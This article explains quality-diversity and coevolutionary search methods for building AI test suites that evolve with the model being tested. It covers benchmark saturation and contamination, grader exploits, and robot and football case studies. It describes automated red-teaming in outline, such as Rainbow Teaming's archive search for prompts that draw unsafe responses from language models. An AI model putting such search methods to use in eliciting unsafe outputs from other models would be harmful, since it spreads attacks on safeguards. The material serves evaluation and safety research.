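# Quality-diversity archives for generating test suites that evolve with the AI model being tested

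## Test suites that change with the model

A test suite for an AI model is a set of challenges and a way to decide whether the model failed each one. A challenge can be an exam question, a software bug to fix, or a request the model should refuse. Usually people write or collect the challenges once and give the same set to every new model. Some researchers use an evolutionary search to write them instead. A program alters challenges the model has already failed to make new ones, tests the model on them, and stores the most effective challenge of each kind in an archive. When the model improves, the search resumes from the archive. This method is a form of quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing that looks for the best solution of each kind, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for a single best solution.

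### How fixed suites wear out

The familiar kind of test suite is the fixed benchmark, which has a list of items, an answer key or checking procedure, and a score. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used coding benchmark of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. For each task, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change passes hidden tests.

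A hand-built red-team suite tests a model for bad behaviour, unlike a benchmark, which measures ability. (Red-teaming a system means attacking it on its owners' behalf to find weaknesses.) Specialists write requests that the model should refuse, and often add harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check for needless refusals. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with 6,000 handwritten prompts of this sort and ran them in seven languages.

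Both kinds of suite lose their use once models pass nearly every test, which evaluators call saturation. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of the requests it should refuse, and its predecessor to 99.69%, a difference within the margin of error. Such a suite would still show if a model had become much worse, but it cannot rank these two. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the company's standard set of disallowed requests as too saturated to be useful for detecting small changes.

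Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into a number. They took the best score on a benchmark (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅), and compared the gap with the noise that comes from having only n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that noise could account for the whole gap. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the formula's use of √n where ordinary statistics would use n, a choice meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison. For a benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the formula treats the 10,000 items as 100 and gives an index of about 0.82. With n, the gap is four and a half standard errors wide and the index is practically zero.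 When Akhtar and colleagues tried n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band, so the order is more reliable than the count of benchmarks at 0.7 or above.

The index also does not measure how high the scores are. Five models all stuck at 30% would get a high value, a situation that Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A benchmark can also saturate because models have mastered the task.

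Contamination is a separate problem. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, a 2025 survey, defines it as benchmark data accidentally getting into a model's training data and inflating its score. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could recite a fix or details of the problem statement for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Given a short hint about one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix that the human programmers had written.

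Rewording test items gives little protection against contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter removed 6.5% of such duplicates. They then trained models on a mix in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded items from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR puzzles that had no duplicate in the mix. In their larger experiments, the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one paired with MuSR, so that comparison was not very informative. Altered challenges in evolved suites are often rewordings of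 one another, so publishing one generation could also teach models a good deal about the next.

Keeping benchmarks private may not reduce saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private.

Developers already replace, by hand, test suites that no longer challenge their models. OpenAI built its newer set of disallowed requests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and was still reporting results on it in August 2026. Anthropic used 140,000 machine-written prompts, with the bad requests disguised and the harmless ones padded with elaborate justifications. The padding raised the refusal rate of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to 8.5% on harmless requests, from 0.09% in the handwritten set. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the padded requests and responded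 harmlessly to more than 99% of the disguised bad ones. Anthropic applied its style changes throughout the set, whereas an evolutionary search builds on the few changes that worked.

### One turn of the loop

Such a search has four parts. The *generator* writes new challenges, usually by altering old ones. The *target* is the model under test. The *grader* decides whether the target failed, and can be a program, a classifier, a judging model or a person. A grader that runs code or inspects a system's state instead of giving an opinion is called a *verifier*. The *archive* has a *cell* for each kind of challenge, and each cell holds the best challenge of that kind found so far, called its *elite*. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built a search like this based on an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, with language models as the generator, target and grader. They used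 it mainly to find prompts that draw unsafe responses, and also to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong.

Suppose an archive sorts trivia questions by eight topics and two lengths, short and long, which makes sixteen cells. Topic and length are the *descriptor*, the features that determine a question's cell. A question's score is the number of times the target model gets it wrong in ten tries.

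The program draws an elite at random. Suppose it comes from the cell for short questions about rivers and reads "Which river is longer, the Loire or the Rhine?" The target gets this question wrong six times in ten. The program also picks a destination, in this case the cell for long questions about astronomy, where the present elite scores only three. The generator receives the river question and the destination, and writes "Measured against the distant stars rather than from one noon to the next, which planet takes longer to turn once on its axis, Mercury or Venus?" The target answers ten times, and the grader compares the answers with the key (Venus) and counts five wrong. Since five is more than three, the new question replaces the astronomy cell's elite, and the next turn begins. If the cell had been empty, the program would have added the question without a comparison.

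The river question served as a *stepping stone* to a question that nobody had in mind when the first entered the archive. The new question kept its form, a choice between two things that people easily mix up. Samvelyan and colleagues give this kind of reuse as a reason for keeping an archive, since a prompt that works for one category of harm may need only small changes to work for another.

Other systems omit or change some of these parts. Bloom, a tool released by Anthropic, writes new scenarios for a chosen behaviour on every run and uses a judging model to score the target. New scenarios are a good defence against contamination, but without an archive, one run does not build on the failures found in the last. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing agents that operate desktop software. The system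 rewrites the tasks and the verifiers together after each round, and keeps a record of the software features that the tasks have covered.

### What a recorded failure can be

The loop keeps whatever the grader records as a failure. A recorded failure can have three different causes. The grader can also make the opposite error and record a success that never happened.

| Name | Meaning | In the trivia archive |
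| --- | --- | --- |
| Real failure | Informed people would confirm it after seeing the challenge and the response | The target answers that the Loire is longer than the Rhine |
| Grader exploit | The grader erred, and that is the only reason for the record | The target answers "the Rhein", and the grader looks only for the spelling "Rhine" |
| Invalid challenge | The challenge is ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly specified, so that failing it shows nothing | "Which planet has the longer day, Mercury or Venus?" |
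| False pass | The response satisfies the grader without doing what the challenge asks | "The Loire and the Rhine are both long rivers" contains the word "Rhine" |

The word "exploit" implies no intention on anyone's part.

The generator might produce the question about the longer day on a later turn, when it shortens the planet question for the short astronomy cell. The long version was sound, but the short one has lost the clause that defined "day". Venus rotates once every 243 Earth days and Mercury once every 59, but the time from one noon to the next is about 117 Earth days on Venus and 176 on Mercury. The answer key lists Venus, so a target that answers "Mercury" is marked wrong even though its answer is defensible. With nine such "failures" in ten, the flawed question may displace a sound one from the cell.

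Real suites contain the same defects. For tests of agents, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts a task as valid only if a program can check success automatically and following the instructions really leads to the expected end state. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't meet this standard. One task is to change a diagram-drawing program, but its hidden tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions, so a working solution fails unless it happens to use that name. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Anyone who collects tasks because models fail them will therefore also collect defective ones.

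False passes make the search discard challenges it should have kept. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns nothing passed 38% of a set of simulated airline-service tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, so doing nothing leaves the booking in the expected state. Thin tests also cause false passes in coding. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that for 9.4% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the defect human reviewers named most often was tests that let incomplete fixes through.

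### Two kinds of transfer

"Transfer" has more than one meaning in work on these methods. *Challenge transfer* means altering a challenge from one cell to make a candidate for another, as when the river question became a planet question. *Solver transfer* means taking a solver trained on one challenge and trying it on another. Solver transfer comes from simulations such as POET, an algorithm that evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that learn to cross them.

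A search against one finished model can use only challenge transfer. The model does not learn during the test, so there is only one solver, and it already faces every challenge in the archive. Solver transfer also becomes possible once a developer alternates testing with retraining. The developer could train one copy of the model on the failures in one cell, try that copy on the other cells, and continue from whichever copy does best.

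Retraining alone is not solver transfer. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a single model, Llama 2-chat 7B, on the combined prompts from twelve archives. On prompts from three further archives, made before the retraining, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 92% to 0.3%. A fresh search against the retrained model brought the rate back up to 39%. The old prompts had stopped exposing most failures, as happens with any fixed suite, but the new search found prompts that did, at least according to the model that graded the responses. Samvelyan and colleagues also use "transfer" for testing a finished prompt on a different target. "Trying the same prompt on another model" is a clearer description, because no one changes the challenge or trains a solver on it.

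### Real failures or a fooled grader

The central question is whether a search of this kind keeps finding real failures as the target improves, or drifts towards challenges that the grader wrongly marks as failures. Some drift occurs even if the grader stays the same, because real failures become rarer while false ones do not. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but wrongly records a failure for 2% of the challenges that the target handles well. If the target fails 200 of 1,000 new challenges, the grader adds 16 false records, and 93% of the recorded failures are real. If the target improves until it fails only 10 in 1,000, about a third of the recorded failures are real, and at 1 in 1,000, about one in twenty is. Selection can make the drift worse, because the generator creates new challenges by altering recorded failures, and the new challenges may inherit whatever made the grader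 err. Better graders reduce the drift, as do people who check the archive and remove bad entries.

Proofs can show when such a search must make progress, under assumptions that often include a correct grader. In simulation, a walker either crosses the course or falls over, which leaves much less room for grader error, so researchers can measure whether stepping stones and transfer help at all. Experiments on language models test the real targets, but most report an *attack success rate*, the share of challenges that the grader marks as failures by the target. This rate counts grader exploits along with real failures.

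Audits, in which people judge a sample again, can separate real model failures from grader errors. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that draw help with cyberattacks, the automatic grader counted every prompt in the archive as a success, while human experts counted 80% to 94%, depending on the target model. An audit's result applies only to the grader as it was when audited. Reports of individual cases prove that a search can exploit its grader in a particular way, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people write up the striking cases. All of these results need a baseline, and the natural one is what a fixed benchmark or a handwritten red-team suite would have found with the same effort.

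## How novelty search and MAP-Elites build an archive

The archive comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed control programs for robots by selection and random change. There, the archive holds solutions, such as programs that steer a robot through a maze, and the score measures how well each one does. To build a test suite, researchers fill the archive with challenges instead, and a challenge scores highly when the model being tested does badly on it.

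### Novelty search

An ordinary evolutionary search scores each candidate by how close it comes to a goal, then keeps and alters the best ones. This fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls and loosens only when the wearer pushes the fingers further in. They call a problem deceptive if a search that follows its score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and favours candidates that behave differently from all earlier ones.

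The researcher first chooses a behaviour measure, a list of numbers that describes what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, two numbers are enough: the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The program runs each new candidate and compares its behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

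ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2. One that stops in an unvisited corner, 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 12, so the program is more likely to select it as a parent. The program also adds a candidate to the archive permanently if its novelty exceeds a fixed threshold. Without the archive, the population could leave a region and later receive high novelty scores for returning to it. The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to decide when to stop.

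Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steered each simulated robot, using six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the goal. The same evolutionary program bred the networks under three scoring rules: closeness to the goal at the end of the run, novelty of the final position, and a random number. They ran the program 40 times per maze under each rule, with up to 250,000 trials in a run.

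| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed by the search for closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, closeness guided the search no better than a random number did. The paper reports three successes for closeness on the hard maze in one passage and four in a later one.

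Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results don't measure how often deception occurs elsewhere. Novelty search also failed in most runs when they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, because robots could drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. It solved this open maze in 5 of 100 runs, and the search for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) makes the more general point that when many behaviours are possible, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to a good solution. Prompts for a language model are more like the open maze than the closed one, because a generator can keep writing new text without making any of it difficult.

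### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites combines variety with a score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it for any problem where a program can score a candidate and measure a few of its features. The user picks the features and divides each into intervals, which makes a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Make a batch of random candidates, score them, measure their features, and put each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
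2. Choose a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy at random.
4. Test the altered copy to get its score and its features.
5. Find the cell that matches those features.
6. If the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, put the new candidate there. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

In the earlier trivia example, the program chose a destination cell before the generator wrote anything. Plain MAP-Elites alters an elite without a target cell and then finds out where the result belongs, because nobody knows in advance, for example, which change to a robot's controller will produce which behaviour. Rainbow Teaming can choose the cell first because a language model can follow an instruction to write a long question about astronomy.

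Researchers use two numbers to describe how full and how good an archive is. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the number of cells. (Mouret and Clune divide by the cells that it is possible to fill, since some combinations of features may not exist.) Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define the QD-score as the sum of the elites' scores over all t cells, with an empty cell counting as zero:

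QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Scores that can be negative need a constant added first, or filling a cell could lower the total.

Take an archive of arithmetic word problems with three rows for the number of steps in the solution and three columns for the number of irrelevant figures in the text. A problem's score is the number of times the target gets it wrong in ten tries. The first batch fills three cells:

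| | No extra figures | One extra figure | Two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 steps | 1 | empty | empty |
| 3–4 steps | empty | 4 | empty |
| 5 or more steps | 3 | empty | empty |

Coverage is 3/9 and the QD-score is 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. Five updates follow.

| Update | Elite chosen | Alteration | Outcome | Coverage | QD-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3–4 steps, one extra (4) | New quantities | Same cell, scores 6, replaces the 4 | 3/9 | 10 |
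| 2 | 1–2 steps, no extra (1) | Adds an irrelevant opening time | First occupant of "1–2 steps, one extra", scores 2 | 4/9 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 or more steps, no extra (3) | New wording | Same cell, scores 2, discarded | 4/9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3–4 steps, one extra (6) | Adds a second irrelevant figure | First occupant of "3–4 steps, two or more", scores 8 | 5/9 | 20 |
| 5 | 3–4 steps, two or more (8) | Removes the extra figures, adds two steps | Lands in "5 or more steps, no extra", scores 5, replaces the 3 | 5/9 | 22 |

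In update 2, the elite might read "A baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each. How much money does the baker take?" The alteration adds "The shop opens at 7." The target gets the new problem wrong in only two of ten tries. A search for the single hardest problem would drop it, but the archive keeps it because its cell was empty, so it can become a parent later. Update 5 uses a parent from a different row and column to improve a cell where a direct attempt had just failed.

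An archive can have high coverage and still contain poor solutions. On the easiest maze that Pugh and colleagues used, one version of MAP-Elites usually reached a QD-score above 950,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Three of its 20 runs scored only 421,000 to 791,000 even though every cell was full, because many of the elites were robots that circled inside a dead end. The QD-score reveals this problem, but it depends entirely on the grader, so a grader exploit fills a cell and raises the total just as a real failure does.

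Luck also inflates the score. Suppose the target's true failure rate on the new problem in update 1 is 40%, the same as on the old one. The target would still have about a one-in-six chance of failing at least six of ten tries, and that lucky score would then make the new problem harder to replace, even with a problem the target truly fails more often. Testing the same challenge repeatedly reduces this effect but requires more runs.

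### Do archives supply better stepping stones?

Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an archive of small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most parents came from nearby cells, though many good elites had a parent at a medium distance. The four full lineages they traced all passed through distant parts of the grid. Over 20 runs, the best network found by MAP-Elites also performed better than the best found by an evolutionary search for performance alone. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

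Altering one elite often produces another, and Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) offer a plausible reason in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. They argue that high-performing solutions have much in common even when they behave differently, so elites from different cells are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible designs. A small change to an elite is then more likely than a random draw to give another good design.

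A harder test comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by picking the ones they like. One chain of visitors reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations, by way of images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made each of six Picbreeder images the goal of an automatic search with the same software. The search matched the simpler images only with needlessly large networks and failed to reach the more complex ones. Slides by Stanley show poor matches even after 30,000 generations. A search that scores images by their resemblance to a skull eliminates the doughnut early, although the visitors reached the skull through it.

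Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to this challenge with an archive in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* The two-page paper reports that quality-diversity search "far outperforms" objective-based search, which selects for resemblance. This supports the idea that an archive protects useful intermediates, but objective-based searches were already well known for failing this challenge.

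The choice of comparison method matters too. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies, including Gaier and colleagues', compare an archive with a search for one objective, and few compare it with methods that pursue several objectives at once. Nordmoen and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*. They evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots with MAP-Elites, with a search for performance alone, and with a search for performance and diversity as two objectives. MAP-Elites found the best robot and was the only method to fill every niche consistently. Its stepping stones were more varied and performed better. When they moved the evolved populations to new and harder environments, the MAP-Elites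 population was also the best at regaining performance. That is encouraging for test suites that have to keep up with a changing model, although the experiment changed only the robots' surroundings and not their task of moving.

### Archives of robot failures

Researchers soon applied such archives to other systems, first to evolve images that fool image classifiers and then to test robots. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a program that helps a person move a robot arm with a joystick. The person steers towards one of two bottles on a table, and the program predicts which bottle the person wants and moves the arm towards it.

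A challenge in this archive consists of the positions of the bottles and five deviations in the path a simulated user tries to follow. Its score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of ten seconds. In one version, the descriptor was the distance between the bottles, divided into 25 intervals, and the total deviation from a straight path, divided into 100, which makes 2,500 cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, a strong optimiser for a single objective. They ran each method for five trials of 10,000 challenges.

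| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Mean time per filled cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 seconds |
| Random sampling | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 seconds |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 seconds |

The last column, which is derived from the other two, shows that MAP-Elites led CMA-ES only because it filled more cells, since the average elite from CMA-ES delayed the arm slightly longer. When the second feature was an estimate of how rational the user's movements were, MAP-Elites widened its lead over random sampling, filling 62.8% of the cells against 22.3%. A single bad deviation can make a user look irrational, so nearly all random scenarios fell at one end of the grid.

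Fontaine and Nikolaidis then replayed elites from different parts of the archive to see why the arm failed. Unsurprisingly, the program guessed the wrong bottle when the user was very erratic and the bottles were close together. But the arm also failed with a nearly perfect user if one bottle stood directly behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle and stayed there while the simulated user kept steering towards the back one.

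The failures had two causes. The program's cost formula sharply lowered the cost of a goal once the arm came near it, so the program overestimated the probability that the front bottle was the goal. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently near each point on the planned path, too gently to overcome the program's own steering. When the drop in cost near goals was removed from the formula, the arm reached the right bottle in both kinds of case. Some of the scenarios were also reproduced on a real arm with a real joystick.

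This is good evidence of a real failure, because it includes a cause, a fix and a reproduction outside the simulator. However, the simulation exaggerated the failure's severity. A user could always free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, so the ten-second timeouts partly reflect how gently the simulated user pushed. A real person would reach the bottle, but would have to work against the robot to do it.

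Simulating every scenario takes a lot of computing time when tasks are more complex. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) added a model that predicts how the person and the robot will behave, and used its predictions to search for scenarios. The system still runs the promising scenarios in the full simulator, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't add a false result to the archive. They too reproduced failures in the real world.

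### A football team's weak positions

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested TiZero, a learned policy trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. Each starting position is a list of coordinates for the ball and the 20 outfield players, and MADRID alters it by shifting the coordinates a little at random.

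The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. A further axis holds 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. Each challenge's score is an estimate of regret, the gap between what TiZero achieves and what it could have achieved. MADRID lets a reference policy play against TiZero from the position, then lets TiZero play against itself from the same position:

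regret ≈ V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

V is the average result of four repetitions, each of which counts as 1 if the first-named side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. The regret is 1 if the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero's games against itself end without a goal.

Regret helps filter out invalid challenges. A hopeless position scores about zero because the reference policy does no better there than TiZero. But MADRID also misses any position that TiZero and all 51 reference policies play equally badly. As references, later versions of TiZero exposed worse failures than early ones, which suggests that a stronger set of references would find more. Developers who test the strongest available model may have no reference that succeeds where it fails.

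Samvelyan and colleagues also tested directly whether stepping stones help MADRID. One control used the same grid, score and rule for replacing elites, but filled the archive with fresh random positions instead of altering elites. It kept pace with MADRID at first and then fell behind, which shows that building on earlier finds helps. A second control, with random positions and no archive, found average regret slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference policies on most random positions. Four repetitions are few for a game with this much chance in it, and each cell keeps its highest estimate, so some of the recorded regret is probably luck.

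In about 90% of the positions that MADRID stored, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The researchers watched the worst cases and described eleven kinds of mistake. For example, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, and failed to stop an opponent who walked the ball past three defenders. These are real failures at football, graded by the game's own record of goals, but the search places players by random shifts, so some of the positions might never arise in a match. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID and then applies the same idea to systems with billions of users, where a program can no longer grade most results with a simple count like goals scored.

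### What the descriptor leaves out

The descriptor determines in advance which differences between tests the archive separates. Suppose it records only the number of steps in a word problem and the number of extra figures. The target gets one problem wrong because of a negation and another because of a change of units. If both problems have three steps and one extra figure, they compete for the same cell and the archive keeps only one. Negation has no category of its own in this archive, even if it causes many of the failures.

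A search can still turn up kinds of failure that no axis measures. MADRID's grid had no feature for offside, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis had no axis for bottles in a line, but people noticed both patterns by watching the elites. Finding such a failure depends on chance, and the archive doesn't show how widespread it is. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding an axis for the new pattern and searching again. It also helps to choose axes that separate causes. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong goal as an axis. This separates failures where the robot guessed the wrong goal from failures where it guessed correctly and still did badly.

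A poor descriptor can also keep the search from making progress. Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptors on mazes much harder than the early ones: the robot's final position, and which of four directions it mostly faced in each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot can produce any of these direction patterns without getting nearer the exit. On both hard mazes, every search driven by direction alone solved the maze less often than a plain search for closeness to the goal, while every search that used final position solved it more often. Searches that used both descriptors were among the best at collecting good robots for each direction pattern, which was the variety the researchers wanted.

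Lehman and Stanley had seen a similar effect. When they measured behaviour by distance to the goal instead of by final position, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. The new measure treated a dead end and a spot on the correct route as the same behaviour if they were equally far from the goal, so the search could lose the route. A coarse grid of final positions did much less harm because it merged only nearby positions. Even with 16 squares, the search took about three times as many trials but still beat a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

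The trivia archive's axes, topic and length, are more like the robot's direction than its final position. A search can visit every topic without finding a hard question, so progress toward hard questions depends on the score within each cell.

One way to address the descriptor problem is to have a program learn the axes. In *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, Cully (2019) recorded a robot's sensor data during each behaviour and trained a program to compress the data into a few numbers. The search used these numbers as its descriptor and retrained the program as it found more behaviours. The resulting collections were similar to those from descriptors that experts had designed for the robot, and significantly better than those from earlier unsupervised methods.

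With learned axes, people don't have to guess every kind of failure beforehand, but the axes have no names, so someone has to read the elites to find out what each axis means. Compression also tends to preserve whatever varies most in the records, which in a collection of prompts could be length or vocabulary, even if the target's failures depend on a single "not". A descriptor learned only from a model's final answers cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a sound calculation that gives the same number.

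## What theory proves about tests that evolve with learners

TiZero and the robot arm's program did not change during the search for their failures. If the tested system changes along with the tests, each improvement to the system alters what counts as a good test. Researchers call this coevolution and have proved a few things about it. In their terms, a learner is whatever the process should improve, such as a sorting program or a model in training, and a test is a challenge for the learner.

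### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every sequence of numbers with as few comparisons as possible. For networks with 16 inputs, people had cut the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the record when Hillis wrote. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence of numbers, so testing a 16-input network on all 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s shows whether it works.

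Hillis put 65,536 sorting networks on a grid and started each one with the same 32 comparisons, which also begin most of the best networks known. In each generation, the program scored every network on a random sample of inputs, removed the worse half, and bred the rest with their neighbours. The best network had 65 comparisons. Once a fairly good network had spread, the population stopped improving. Much of the testing was also wasted, because after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests.

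Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each member of a second population was a group of 10 to 20 inputs, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Tests could easily score points by exploiting any flaw that many networks shared, so no flawed design could dominate for long. The best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record low.

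Hillis says the results were consistently better and faster with evolving tests, but doesn't give the number of runs. He also tried changing the tests over time without evolving them, but left those results out of the paper, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came just from changing the tests.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell compared learners given new random tests in every generation with learners given evolving tests. The learners were rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each 0 or 1, based only on a cell's own value and those of its three neighbours on each side. A rule passes a test if it turns the whole row into whichever digit was in the majority at the start. Rules of the most sophisticated kind appeared in 86 of 100 runs with evolving tests and 2 of 100 with random tests.

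In a third version, only the proportion of 1s in each test evolved, and the program drew a new random row with that proportion every time. It succeeded in 23 runs. Adjusting the difficulty helped somewhat, but most of the gain came from tests that targeted particular weaknesses. Mediocre rules classified a row by whether it contained a long block of equal cells, and the evolving tests developed blocks of the minority digit, which caused those rules to give wrong answers.

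### Every test as an objective

An average score can hide a learner's one special ability. Pareto coevolution avoids this by treating every test as a separate objective. Write G(a, t) for the outcome of learner a on test t. Learner a *dominates* learner b if

G(a, t) ≥ G(b, t) for every test t, and G(a, t) > G(b, t) for at least one.

Suppose three learners take five tests, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

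| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A dominates B because it passes every test that B passes and also T2. C ties with B for the lowest total, but nothing dominates C because only C passes T4.

Running tests takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know which ones can be dropped. De Jong and Pollack (2003) answered this in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* with what they call a complete evaluation set. A test separates learner a from learner b if a does better on it than b. Whether a dominates b depends only on whether any test separates a from b and whether any test separates b from a. A smaller set of tests that preserves these two facts for every pair of learners therefore preserves every dominance relation. Keeping one test for each ordered pair (a, b) where some test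 separates a from b is enough.

| Ordered pair | Tests that separate it |
| --- | --- |
| A over B | T2 |
| A over C | T2, T3 |
| B over A | none |
| B over C | T3 |
| C over A | T4 |
| C over B | T4 |

T2, T3 and T4 together separate all five pairs that the full set of tests separates, so T1 and T5 are unnecessary. The other three are all needed. Without T3, for example, C would seem to dominate B, because neither remaining test would show B's advantage over C.

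De Jong and Pollack give an upper limit of n² tests for n learners. No test separates a learner from itself, so n(n − 1) tests are enough. For ten learners, that is at most 90 tests, even if the original suite had a million.

Their theorem goes further and connects the tests to ability. It supposes that each learner has some underlying abilities that nobody can observe directly, and it requires that

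a exceeds b in some ability ⇔ some possible test t has G(a, t) > G(b, t).

If this holds, dominance on a complete evaluation set is the same as dominance in the underlying abilities. The requirement is that every difference in ability shows up on some test and that no test shows a difference where there is none. The second condition amounts to having a perfect grader and sound challenges.

The theorem also covers only the learners in the table. Suppose a new learner, D, matches A on the first four tests but passes T5. On the reduced set of T2, T3 and T4, D looks identical to A. A suite trimmed to the tests that separate today's models may fail to distinguish the next model from them.

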